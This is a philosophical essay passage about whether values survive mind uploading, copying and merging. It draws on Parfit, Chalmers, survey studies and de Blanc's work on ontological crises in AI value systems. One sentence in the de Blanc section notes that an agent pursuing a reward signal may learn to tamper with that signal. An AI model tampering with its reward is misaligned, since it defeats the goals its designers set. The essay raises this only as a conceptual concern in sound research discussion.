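The pizza eater's contradiction already existed, but copying, merging and deleting minds could also create conflicts within values that have never caused trouble. According to the online discussion behind the argument against a recognisable result, many present-day values seem to depend on the assumption that human minds are indivisible and cannot be copied or merged. Without that assumption, it becomes hard to say what would satisfy those values. The discussion's main example is giving everybody's views equal weight. Because the claim covers many values but not all, it needs to be checked one value at a time.

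### How to run the test

1. Take one value, and list the reasons people give for its verdicts in ordinary cases.
2. State what has to be true of persons for those reasons to agree.
3. Describe a case in which that is false, and keep everything else as ordinary as possible.
4. Work out which verdict each reason supports in the new case, and compare them.

Some values are easy to extend to such minds. People think torturing someone for fun is wrong because it hurts and because the victim doesn't want it. If uploads can feel pain, both reasons apply to a copy, a merged mind and a mind due to be deleted tomorrow.

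Many researchers distrust strange cases like these. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, describe the researchers' complaint that someone who wants to know what makes a heart a heart should read an anatomy textbook, not invent stories. Some philosophers reply that they are studying what people believe about persons. That reply is better here than in many debates about identity, because the test is meant to find out what the woman in the clinic values, and her reaction to a strange case is some evidence of that. It would be a poor reply if the question were only whether an upload really is her.

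### Promises, property, guilt and love

Suppose the woman owns a flat, owes her brother £10,000 and has promised a friend to keep a secret. The clinic uploads her without harming her body, so two people now remember buying the flat, borrowing the money and making the promise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, discusses a similar case, in which uploading a man called Dave leaves a biological BioDave and a digital DigiDave. He finds it natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave should have some rights, but no right to Dave's possessions or friends.

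Other people are more willing to share. Protzko (2023) studied whether people think that obligations follow the mind, the body or both. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) describes one of the study's cases, in which surgeons swap the brains of Jane and Anne after Jane has paid for a gym membership. Some participants gave the membership to Jane's body and some to her mind, but the most common answer was both. A gym can admit a second person at very little cost, but sharing the woman's flat could be harder because it may have only one bedroom.

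Her debt is easier. Her brother lent the money once, so he should be repaid once, and he can reasonably ask either of them. If only the body owed the money, a debtor could escape by uploading herself and letting the body die. The promise to keep a secret has to bind both of them, or it would be worth nothing to the friend, but only one of them has to keep a promise to drive the friend to hospital. If the two merge after promising the same Saturday to different people, the merged woman will have to break one promise, but people already make conflicting promises without being copied. In most of these cases, the reason for the promise or debt settles who has to do what. Their claims to the flat do conflict, but courts already divide property between people with equally good claims.

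Responsibility for past acts is less clear. Suppose a man embezzles money on Monday and makes an uploaded copy of himself on Tuesday. People might hold him responsible because he did it, because punishing him deters others, or because he may well do it again. Karnofsky gives a version of the last reason in *What counts as death?*, where he says it makes sense to hold his own future self responsible for his actions because they predict what that self will do. By this reasoning, the upload is as responsible as the original man. Deterrence also favours holding both responsible, since otherwise one could spend the money while the other was in prison.

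If the order is reversed, he uploads himself on Monday and the man in the body embezzles on Tuesday. The upload has the same character and is probably just as likely to steal, but has stolen nothing. Most people would presumably call him innocent. If so, whether someone committed the crime matters to them apart from how likely he is to steal in the future. Nobody has to separate these two reasons while each criminal has one body and one past.

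Deciding the punishment is harder. If the Monday theft deserves four years in prison, and both the man and the upload serve four years, one crime has led to eight years of punishment. If they serve two years each, each has served less than he deserved. And if the innocent upload from the reversed case merges with the thief, the resulting mind will remember both stealing the money and being shocked to hear about the theft, and it will be impossible to imprison the thief without also imprisoning the innocent upload.

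The woman's husband loves her for her humour, for their twenty years together, and simply as her. The upload has her humour and remembers the twenty years. Perhaps he could love both women without loving either less, as parents do when they expect one child and have twins. But he promised to be faithful to one person, and both women remember the promise. To find out what he loves, we could ask how he would feel if the clinic deleted the upload after the three of them had lived together for a month. If he would grieve even with his wife beside him, he had come to love the upload as an individual. If he wouldn't, his love may have been for a character and a history that his wife still has. He may well not know how he would feel, which counts as a failure by the standard set for this task.

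### Three claims about survival

Survival is harder than any of these because a rule for sharing would not help. People can divide money or a prison sentence between two people, but the woman wants to know whether she has a future at all. Many people would accept each of the following three claims about her. In these claims, "what matters in survival" means whatever gives someone reason to care about a future person as they care about their own future.

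- Replacement: if the clinic uploads her and destroys her body in the process, the upload preserves what matters in her survival.
- Backup: if the clinic uploads her and leaves her alive, the upload does not make her later death harmless to her.
- Independence: whether a future person preserves what matters in her survival cannot depend on whether somebody else exists.

She came to the clinic because she accepts the replacement claim. For the backup claim, suppose a technician tells her that the scan went well, the upload is awake next door, and he will now kill her painlessly. She would probably not be reassured. The independence claim seems plausible because whether she wakes up as the person next door should depend on her and that person, not on whether anyone else also wakes up.

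The three claims cannot all be true:

1. Suppose the scan destroys her body and the upload wakes up. By the replacement claim, the upload preserves what matters.
2. Now suppose a gentler scan produces exactly the same upload but leaves her unharmed. The only difference is that she is still alive in the next room.
3. By the independence claim, that difference cannot matter. The upload therefore preserves what matters in this case too.
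4. A minute later she dies. The upload lacks her last minute, but otherwise she has everything that was enough in the first case.
5. Her death has therefore cost her about as much as losing a minute of memories would, which contradicts the backup claim.

People can lose more than a minute of memory to sedatives or a blow to the head, and nobody thinks that someone has died. This weakens the argument that the conflict could be resolved by saying the woman became someone else in the minute after the scan, because she lived through something the upload never experienced, and that this other person is the one who dies. The argument would be much stronger if she had lived another ten years after the scan, and the backup claim might then be true for that reason alone. But the conflict arises even when she lives for only a minute.

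Her death might also be bad because it leaves one person with a good life ahead instead of two. That is an excellent reason for a doctor to save her, but it doesn't seem to be what she fears when the technician comes in.

So she has to give something up, and what the clinic offers her depends on which claim it is:

| Position | Claim it gives up | If the scan destroys her body | If she dies a minute after a harmless scan |
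|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading is death | Replacement | She dies | She dies |
| She survives as whoever continues her most closely | Independence | She survives | She dies, if the minute settled who she was |
| Identity is not what matters | Backup | What matters continues | What matters continues, less a minute |

### If uploading is death

On biological theories of identity, a person survives only if their brain or body survives intact. Chalmers sets out a related argument for pessimism about uploading without mentioning biology. When BioDave is still alive, DigiDave is not Dave. If DigiDave isn't Dave in that case, he isn't Dave when the scan destroys the body either. So a scan that destroys the body kills Dave and leaves behind something like a digital twin. The premises resemble the backup and independence claims, and the conclusion is that the replacement claim is false.

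The main difficulty is gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him. But if he survives each of them, after 100 months he has survived as a machine. Someone who denies this has to say that one particular operation killed him or, if the surgeons replace one neuron at a time, that replacing one particular neuron did.

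A pessimist can reply that the intermediate stages matter. A ship that gets a new plank every month is arguably still the same ship, whereas a copy built in another yard is not. By that reasoning, the woman should choose gradual surgery over the clinic's scan. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the safest kind, but he then imagines speeding it up from months to hours, minutes and seconds, and finds it hard to see where survival would turn into death. Whether the ship is the same ship also seems partly a matter of words, but the woman is unlikely to think that of her own survival.

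### If a rival can make the difference

Closest-continuer theories keep the replacement claim by rejecting independence. They hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if any is close enough. The woman's closest continuer is therefore the upload if the scan destroys her body, and the person still in that body if the scan leaves her unharmed.

This fits how people usually talk, but it makes her survival depend on events that seem to have nothing to do with her. If the technician forgets to destroy the body, the upload next door is someone else, though nothing about the upload has changed. The theory also needs a rule for what happens when the body dies later. If the upload becomes her at that point, her death is harmless, and the theory gives up the backup claim as well as independence. To keep the backup claim, its defenders have to add that her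 identity was permanently settled when both she and the upload existed.

### Parfit and fission

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued, in a 1971 paper and in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that people care about the wrong thing when they ask whether a future person will be them. His argument uses living brains rather than computers, and imagines that surgeons can transplant half a brain and that either half can support someone's memories and character.

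1. If they transplant one half of his brain and destroy the other, he survives.
2. If they transplant both halves into different bodies, two people wake up. Each is related to him exactly as the single survivor was.
3. He can't be identical to both, because they are two different people. One might be asleep while the other was awake.
4. Nothing favours one of them over the other, so he is identical to neither.
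5. Yet this cannot be as bad as death, because each of them has everything that made the single transplant a success. Two successes don't add up to a failure.
6. So he can lose identity without losing what matters.

Parfit used the term "relation R" for what matters in survival. It consists of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and overlapping chains of these links. One person can have this relation to two later people, but can't be identical to both.

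The fifth step relies on the independence claim, so a closest-continuer theorist can reject it by saying that the presence of the second person does make the difference. The argument also doesn't establish that uploading preserves what matters, since each survivor in Parfit's case has half of a living brain. Someone could accept all six steps and still hold that what matters is the continued life of some part of the brain. To reach the replacement claim, Parfit also needs the view that the psychological links are enough, whatever carries them.

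He held that view, and he applied it to a machine that scans him on Earth and builds a replica on Mars while leaving him alive. He thought the replica was clearly someone else, since it would feel nothing if he pinched himself and would live another forty years if he died of a heart attack. But he also concluded that having a replica carry on was about as good as ordinary survival. That means giving up the backup claim, at least where he and the replica have had little time to diverge.

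Parfit also described a less troubling case that involves merging. He imagines that he can separate the two halves of his brain at will and rejoin them. In a maths exam he has two ideas for the last problem but time for only one, so he divides his mind, works on both at once and then reunites it to write down the answer. He thought it natural to say that both streams of thought were his, because there was only one body and the division was short. If there had been two bodies, living at opposite ends of the earth, he thought it would be intolerable to deny that they were different people. So his willingness to speak of one person depended on how long the two streams were separated and how far apart they were, and both are matters of degree.

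Karnofsky thinks that a new person replaces him at every moment, and that he cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends and family. If someone vaporised him and built a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. If someone split his brain and combined each half with half of somebody else's, he would care about the two results more than about a stranger, but less than about himself an hour from now. He suggests that readers who find this horrifying try believing it for a week, and predicts that they will soon feel and act normally.

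Karnofsky may be right that people could get used to the idea of being constantly replaced, but it probably suits some values better than others. He says he wants his projects and relationships to continue, and doesn't much care about his future selves existing for its own sake. A copy could continue those projects and relationships. But if the woman in the clinic wants above all to go on having experiences herself, believing in constant replacement might only convince her that she can't.

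### If survival comes in degrees

Another response to gradual replacement is that Dave survives to a large degree as the person with 1% silicon, and to a smaller degree as each later person. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, and adds that by the same reasoning the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us.

He takes what he calls the deflationary view more seriously. On this view, there are facts about bodies, causes and memories, but no deeper fact about whether someone survives. People have many different relations to their future selves. Each gives them some reason to care about those selves, but none is survival itself. People still have to decide how much to value each kind of future, which is partly a matter of convention. At present BioDave may have a stronger claim than DigiDave to be Dave, but people could come to count them equally.

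Treating survival as a matter of degree only partly resolves the conflict between the three claims. Suppose the woman gives a total weight of 1 to everything that connects her with her future self in ordinary life, with psychological links making up a share p and having the same living body making up the rest. If the clinic destroys her body, the upload preserves p, and she loses 1 − p. If she dies a minute after a harmless scan, her best remaining future falls from 1 to p, so (ignoring the minute) she loses 1 − p again. Both losses are minor if p is 0.9 and nearly as bad as an ordinary death if p is 0.2. No value of p makes destructive uploading almost harmless and death beside a fresh upload a catastrophe, so she can hold moderate versions of these two claims but not strong versions of both. Chalmers thinks that on the deflationary view the difference in value between uploading and waking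 up is at worst small, which corresponds to a high p.

### What people say

Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys them and rebuilds them from new matter. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of identity, 67% chose survival and 22% death. Among those who favoured a biological theory, 12% chose survival and 70% death.

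The organisers ran a larger survey in 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed. On the teletransporter, 35% favoured survival and 40% death. The change from the earlier survey doesn't show that opinion moved, because the 2020 survey covered many more departments and these percentages leave out people who skipped the question. The organisers also added a question about mind uploading, described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered it, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, and 18.4% gave another answer.

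In the same survey, only 19% favoured a biological theory of identity, so that theory can't explain most of the "death" answers. Some respondents may think that an upload would not be conscious and so could not be the same person. The survey gives some support for this, since only 39% of those who answered a question about other minds thought that some future AI systems would be conscious. The 54% who answered "death" therefore probably include both people who reject the replacement claim and people who think an upload would not be conscious.

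The best-known evidence on ordinary people's views comes from *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018). The paper reports four studies with 952 participants in total: 268 people in the United States who took part online, two groups of visitors to a public library in Finland (160 and 221 people), and 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations. Participants read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each of them to a computer. When they finish, his body falls limp and he wakes up in the computer. Participants then rated, among other things, whether he had acted irresponsibly and whether what he did should be illegal.

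People who cared more about moral purity condemned the man more for uploading his mind, as did people who scored higher on sexual disgust in the two studies that measured it. Science fiction fans approved of him more. These effects were modest. In the student study, approval was 0.21 points higher for each additional point of interest in science fiction on a seven-point scale, 0.17 points lower for each point of sexual disgust, and 0.14 points lower for each point of concern for purity. Together, the three explained about 9% of the variation. It made no detectable difference whether he moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, or whether his heart stopped along with his brain.

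Laakasuo and colleagues infer that people see uploading as a way of extending life and not as dying, partly because people who feared death more also approved more of uploading. But that effect was small and lost statistical significance when they took disgust into account. They also say that people who condemn suicide approved more of uploading. But the paper says higher scores on its suicide scale mean greater approval of suicide, which would mean that people who approve of suicide were the ones who approved more of uploading. A larger problem is that the story tells participants that the scientist wakes up in the computer. Anyone who accepts the story has already accepted that he survives, so their ratings are about whether he should have uploaded himself. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) later surveyed 1,007 people and found the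 least approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered.

Weaver and Turri asked about identity more directly. In their first experiment, 100 people in the United States read about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter at home. Half read that one figure steps out on Venus, where his wife hugs him. The other half read that a second figure also steps out on Mars, where his mother hugs him. In the second group, 70% said the best description was that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother, and 56% ticked both planets when asked where he was. In another experiment, with 101 people, surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies, and 73% of those who read about both bodies said he hugged both women. People gave similar answers in further experiments where the two figures stayed apart for up to a week.

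De Freitas and Rips doubt that people mean this literally. If they did, they would have no rule that one person can be in only one place, and the second copy in the clinic should trouble them less than it troubles philosophers. In the experiments, participants who imagined being duplicated mostly identified with a single individual, and which one depended on what other candidates existed. They were more likely to identify with the copy if the original had been killed, and those who did tended to switch back if the original was revived. When two equally good copies replaced the original, fewer participants said they were both copies after being asked about practical consequences, such as whether both could share a bedroom with the original's spouse. Participants also said they could not imagine having both points of view at once.

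These results suggest that many people implicitly reject the independence claim and decide who someone is by comparing the candidates, as in closest-continuer theories. This is not necessarily a mistake, but it is awkward for anyone who expected ordinary opinion to support Parfit's argument, which depends on the independence claim.

### From present answers to considered ones

An extrapolation would start from these answers, but how to interpret them is disputed. *Folk concepts of person and identity* (2014) questions whether current experiments can distinguish judging that someone is the same person from judging that they are very similar. Derek's mother, for example, might hug the man in either case. Knobe (2026) considers whether people who have to choose one answer may also feel drawn to the opposite one. If so, a 54% majority for "death" could include many people who are torn, and an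 extrapolation based only on their choices would miss the conflict it was meant to resolve. By contrast, *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* found no inconsistency across the cases it tested, and explains people's answers by a very minimal idea of what survival requires. If that result holds more widely, the woman might have less inconsistency to resolve than the three claims suggest.

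Philosophers have thought about the subject for longer, and they still disagree. Most who took both PhilPapers surveys, eleven years apart, gave much the same answers to the shared questions. This is evidence against the hope that a little more reflection would lead everyone to agree. It is weaker evidence against CEV, which assumes people who know far more and think far better than any philosopher.

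The bedroom question is probably the closest these studies come to testing reflection. After people considered a consequence of their answer, fewer of them gave that answer. But the consequence they considered was sharing a spouse. If they had been asked which copy the technician may painlessly delete, more of them might have said that both copies are the original and neither may die. To learn what people would think after reflection, researchers would have to show them the replacement, backup and independence claims together, vary the order, and ask which one they would drop.

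Experience with uploads might change more minds than argument would. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who uploaded gradually, the belief that the process kills will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". The prediction is plausible, but it would come true whether or not the process kills, because an accurate emulation would claim to be the same person in either case.

How much this matters depends on whether there is a fact to get wrong. Chalmers leaves open that there is a further fact about survival that nobody could infer even from complete knowledge of the woman's brain and the upload's. If there is, she is like Fred, who wants the diamond but may choose the wrong box. She wants to live, and even if later generations unanimously approved of uploading, they could be wrong about whether she would survive it. On the deflationary view, there is no further fact. An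 AI could tell her everything about the scan, the upload and the body, and she would still have to decide how much of her concern for tomorrow should go to the person in the computer.

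## Translating values when the idea of a person changes

The woman in the clinic has always stated her values in terms of persons. She wants one person to go on living, owes money to another and is married to a third. A complete description of what the clinic does might include bodies, scans, memories and running programs, some of which split and perhaps later merge, but no persons. She would have to restate her values in the terms of that description before she could tell from it whether she had got what she wanted. This is the problem of an ontological crisis. An ontology here means the set of things that a model of the world contains.

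The idea comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects, so it is no longer obvious which states of the world would meet the goal.

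Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same however its model of the world changes. AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way and maximises a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and the agent may learn to tamper with the signal. Copying would also cause difficulty, because two running copies have two streams of input, and a goal about "my inputs" depends on which of them are mine.

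### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

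The translation has three steps:

1. Start with a utility function, U, that gives a number to every state of the old model.
2. Construct a map, φ, from the new model's states to the old model's. A new state may have no exact counterpart, so φ assigns it a set of probabilities over the old states.
3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by those probabilities. In symbols, the new utility function is U∘φ.

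The difficult part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, regardless of how anyone labels the states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should match them nearly exactly.

To find such a map, he also looks for a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new, which need not be a true inverse. He then checks how well each model can simulate the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

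De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He chooses the two maps that minimise the total

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

De Blanc gives the example of an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. The agent can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that place has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thinks the agent should obviously still aim for the right end, or possibly for the place one step short of it.

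He ran a computer search from random starting points. It found several maps that no small adjustment could improve, and the best of ten runs gave this result:

| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Place 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Place 2 (probability 0.503) or place 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | Place 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Place 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as it should, and the maps preserve most of the information about where it is. If we translate one of the old middle places into the new model and back, we recover it with a probability of about 0.85. If we translate the new corridor's middle place into the old model and back, we recover it with a probability of only 0.276, because the old corridor had nothing like it.

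This goal was easy to translate because both corridors have a right end that the agent can see. Suppose instead that each step to the right added the same value, giving the four old places utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. De Blanc's map would give the five new places utilities of roughly 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, making the two middle steps worth half as much as the others. Spacing the values evenly would give 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Both translations fit the old goal, but they lead to different choices. If the agent can have the second place for certain or toss a coin between the first and third, it prefers the second place under De Blanc's translation and is indifferent under the evenly spaced one.

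The woman's case is harder still. Suppose her old model has two states, alive and dead, worth 1 and 0. The new model has four, since her body may or may not be alive and an upload may or may not be running. Whatever φ is, the value of each new state is an average of 1 and 0. A future in which her body is alive and an upload is running can therefore never be worth more than 1, the old value of her being alive. That may be the right answer, but it follows from averaging, not from considering whether surviving twice is better than surviving once.

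When only the upload is running, whether the old model classes the person as alive or dead depends on what it counts as an observation. The upload matches "alive" if an observer checks whether somebody answers to her name, but "dead" if he checks for a heartbeat. Before uploading, these checks always agreed. Her own observations don't help, because the method gives an agent one observation at a time and after the scan there may be two people observing different things. De Blanc assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and lists their replacement as an open problem. He also calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and hoped it would prompt others to find better ones.

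### Why people patch their values

The computer engineer Wei Dai applies the idea to people in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours, which the new model does not provide.

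Wei Dai thinks people's models of the world resemble the robot's original one in dividing things into oneself, other people and "dumb matter". In such a model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and being selfish only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

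Even so, people kept functioning when they learned about atoms. Wei Dai's explanation is that they never translated their values, but kept the old model and the old values and added rules of thumb that use physics for particular purposes. An anaesthetist, for example, can use the chemistry of nerve cells to prevent pain without deciding which movements of particles pain consists of, though this relies on everyone agreeing who the patient is. Wei Dai considers the approach rather clever, but he doubts that it would work in a future where people have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries.

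Pain needs a more careful definition than many other things do, because it matters whether something is in pain. Nobody has to settle whether an apple carved out of marble is an apple, since it rarely matters what we call it.

Wei Dai is not sure that values will survive a change of ontology more or less intact, as some people assume. Evolution put people's models together piecemeal and without foresight, so there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy someone who dislikes moral arbitrariness. He thinks we should take seriously the possibility that no solution exists, in which case some nihilism would be justified. He also hopes somebody will find a general procedure for translating values from any ontology to any other, which might solve several ethical problems at once.

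There is not much evidence on how people cope with such changes. The reference page *Ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as a clear example, but Wei Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, since a world of oneself, other people and matter isn't very different from the same world with a god. A commenter on his essay objected that the two worlds would be very different for a believer who derived every duty from the rule of doing what God wants. Wei Dai doubted that anyone's values really had that structure, because believers often break what they take to be God's commands. Another commenter brought up free will. When people learn that they are physical systems, some deny it, some revise their idea of free will and some give it up, and it is hard to say which of these counts as success.

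Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, is impressed by how well most people get through ontological crises. He attributes this to the looseness of their values. A person has somewhat different values over morning coffee and on an evening walk, and thinks about the new picture of the world from many such standpoints before the standpoints gradually merge. This is plausible, although Gillis offers no data for it, but it doesn't explain how the person's values could survive the crisis. On his account, people cope because they are open to value drift, which an extrapolation has to guard against.

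One participant in the discussion argued that no translation is necessary, because the world produces a picture in someone's brain and the brain judges the picture. Together, these steps already form a procedure that leads from states of the world to judgements, whatever the world consists of. Wei Dai answered that such a procedure would have to accept every possible state of the world, and he couldn't see what it would be. There also seem to be too many of these procedures. The woman might judge that her upload was alive and frightened if she met it as a face on a screen, but feel nothing if a technician showed it to her as a list of files.

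### One translation, several or none

A value could have one natural translation, several equally good ones, or none. A participant in the same discussion suggested that CEV seems to assume each value has only one, or at least that having several would do no harm.

Mathematicians often have to extend a concept to cases that its first definition did not cover, and sometimes only one extension makes sense. For example, 4³ means 4 × 4 × 4, but repeated multiplication doesn't define 4^½. Multiplying powers of 4 adds their exponents, and if that rule is to hold for fractions too, 4^½ × 4^½ must equal 4, so 4^½ is 2 if we want a positive number.

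Derivatives are less straightforward. The first derivative of a function is its rate of change, the second derivative is the rate of change of that, and a half-derivative would lie between the function and its first derivative. The participant who raised this example had heard that there were several definitions and that none of them was the real one. Somebody else had assumed that they would agree for well-behaved functions. But two of the standard definitions disagree even about the constant function 1. Both use the half-integral, which gives the ordinary integral if we apply it twice:

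I^½ f(t) = (1/√π) ∫₀ᵗ f(s)/√(t − s) ds.

To get a half-derivative, we take a half-integral and an ordinary derivative, and the order matters:

- On the Riemann-Liouville definition, the half-integral comes first. The half-integral of 1 is 2√(t/π), and the derivative of that is 1/√(πt).
- On Caputo's definition, the derivative comes first. The derivative of 1 is 0, and the half-integral of 0 is 0.

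Both definitions agree with ordinary differentiation at whole orders, as long as the function is smooth enough. The kind of rule that settled 4^½ can't decide between them, because taking either half-derivative of 1 twice gives 0, just as the ordinary derivative does. Each definition keeps a property of ordinary differentiation that the other loses. Caputo's gives a constant a derivative of 0, since a constant doesn't change. The Riemann-Liouville definition has one formula for all powers of t, including t⁰, which is 1, whereas Caputo's needs an exception for t⁰.

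The woman is in a similar position, because her memories and her living body have always continued together. "I survive" could be translated as "my memories continue" or as "my living body continues", and both have been true on every day of her life so far. But a mathematician can use Caputo's definition for one problem and the other definition for the next, while the woman has to decide whether to have the scan.

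Whether a value has any translation depends on what we require of one. If a translation only has to agree with the old value in familiar cases, there will nearly always be several. As one participant argued about Wei Dai's robot, requiring it to still collect change in an ordinary house leaves a great deal open, so the problem seems to have too few constraints rather than too many. Extra requirements can rule out every translation. The replacement, backup and independence claims about survival are each reasonable, but no translation satisfies all three. A ban on arbitrary choices can do the same, because someone who accepts only a principled choice between two equally good translations has to reject both. So whether the woman has several translations or none may depend on how much arbitrariness she can accept.

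### Asking why the concept mattered

The most practical suggestion in the discussion is to keep asking why we care about a concept until we reach a reason we can translate. Suppose a woman believes that nobody else should read her diary, and it is unclear whether her upload counts as somebody else. If she wants privacy because she would hate other people to learn her secrets, the upload can read the entries she wrote before the scan, since it already knows what they say, but not the later ones. We can reach this answer without deciding whether the upload is her.

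If several translations still seem possible, this suggestion implies that we probably have not asked "why?" often enough. If the value turns out to be terminal, we can use our other values to choose, for instance by preferring a simple translation to a complicated one.

This works well for values that only looked terminal, and there may be many of those. It can go wrong if people make up a reason because someone has asked for one. The woman might have several reasons that support different translations, as with the reasons for blaming an embezzler and his copy. And if she simply wants to go on having experiences, she may have no further reason to give, and it would be strange to let simplicity decide whether she is about to die.

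### Rescuing a value

Yudkowsky answers with a thought experiment in *Rescuing the utility function* (Arbital, 2016) about people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and some people despair and conclude that heat doesn't exist. Yudkowsky thinks they have mixed up a fact with a value judgement. Heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, but warm water is still warm, and it doesn't follow that only basic ingredients can be valuable.

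His rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. To apply it, we can ask what we would have thought if we had always known the truth and nobody had suggested it was upsetting.

He acknowledges that consistency alone doesn't require this. Someone who no longer cares about warmth at all and someone who values the motion of particles are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. He is addressing people who are still confused, and asks them whether it makes sense to resolve the confusion by caring about nothing. This is a good reply to nihilism, since giving up a value is as much a choice as translating it. It is less useful to someone who has to choose between two translations.

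Arbital considers a more complicated case, in which people treated the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as a single valuable thing. When they learn that the two are physically different, they might keep valuing both or change how they feel about one of them. These people have experienced each kind of heat separately, but the woman has never met anyone whose memories continued in a different body. Her closest experience may be of a relative with severe dementia, whose body was still alive after most of the memories had gone.

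Asking what she would have thought if she had always known about uploading doesn't settle it either, because the answer could depend on how uploading was done where she grew up. Children in a town where clinics always destroy the body might think people obviously survive as uploads, while children in a town where the original always walks home afterwards might find it equally obvious that an upload is somebody else.

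Sometimes a value rests on a theory that turns out to be false. People once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. If someone had decided that caloric was what made heat good, Yudkowsky recommends that they go back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and start again from there, rather than value the most similar real fluid. If there is no God, he would treat the belief that goodness is whatever God commands in the same way. But he also describes Alice, who believes in private property and is troubled to learn that even her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her belief in property never depended on a mistake about atoms, so she may be able to keep nearly all of it.

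How the woman's values translate depends largely on why she believes there can only be one of her. If she inferred it from the existence of an indivisible soul, and no such soul exists, she can go back to what she felt before she had that theory. If she was born with the feeling, she has no earlier view to go back to and has to fit the feeling to the facts as well as she can.

Arbital leaves open how much of someone's moral thinking an extrapolation should preserve. The extrapolation might keep every explicit theory that doesn't need an enormous stretch, distrust the theories that people reached by fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings that came before any theory. Keeping only those feelings could lose a great deal, even though it looks like the most cautious option. Babies are not born believing that all thinking beings have rights, and people may have reached that belief partly through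 factual mistakes. For example, Christian ideas about souls seem to have contributed to the movement against slavery. But Arbital also gives the argument that most people's moral theories are incoherent, evil or both, and would stop an extrapolation from cohering.

One proposal discussed on Arbital is to let a single person look at the results of two extrapolation methods and reject the one that horrifies them. Arbital's counterargument is that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later people valued a glorious death in battle. Even if an extrapolation uses all the facts, whether the person recognises the resulting values could therefore depend on how much of their moral thinking somebody decided to keep.

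### Concern without a theory of persons

The philosopher Mark Johnston questions whether people's concern for persons needs rescuing. He was responding to Parfit, who concluded from cases of fission that identity is not what matters in survival, and proposed that people change some of their attitudes accordingly. *Lidské identity, lidské hodnoty*, a Czech book about this debate, gives pride and shame as examples of these attitudes. People can be proud only of their own successes and ashamed only of their own acts.

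Johnston objects to Parfit's method of using a metaphysical theory of persons to justify such attitudes, because people didn't acquire them from a theory. A man can love his sister and look forward to seeing her on Sunday without any opinion about what makes her the same person from week to week. If he learns that there is no deeper fact about her identity, he has no new reason to love her less. Johnston adds that if things stopped mattering whenever they turned out to consist of something simpler, nothing would matter, since everything consists of particles. That would include the psychological links between earlier and later people, which Parfit thinks do matter.

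Johnston allows that someone who undergoes fission might reasonably care about both resulting people as they care about themselves. He denies that such a rare case shows that identity is unimportant in ordinary life. He also told The ORB that our concept of a person depends on generalisations that work in the usual cases, not on exact conditions that cover every case. A strong intuition about a teletransporter is therefore poor evidence about what identity consists in.

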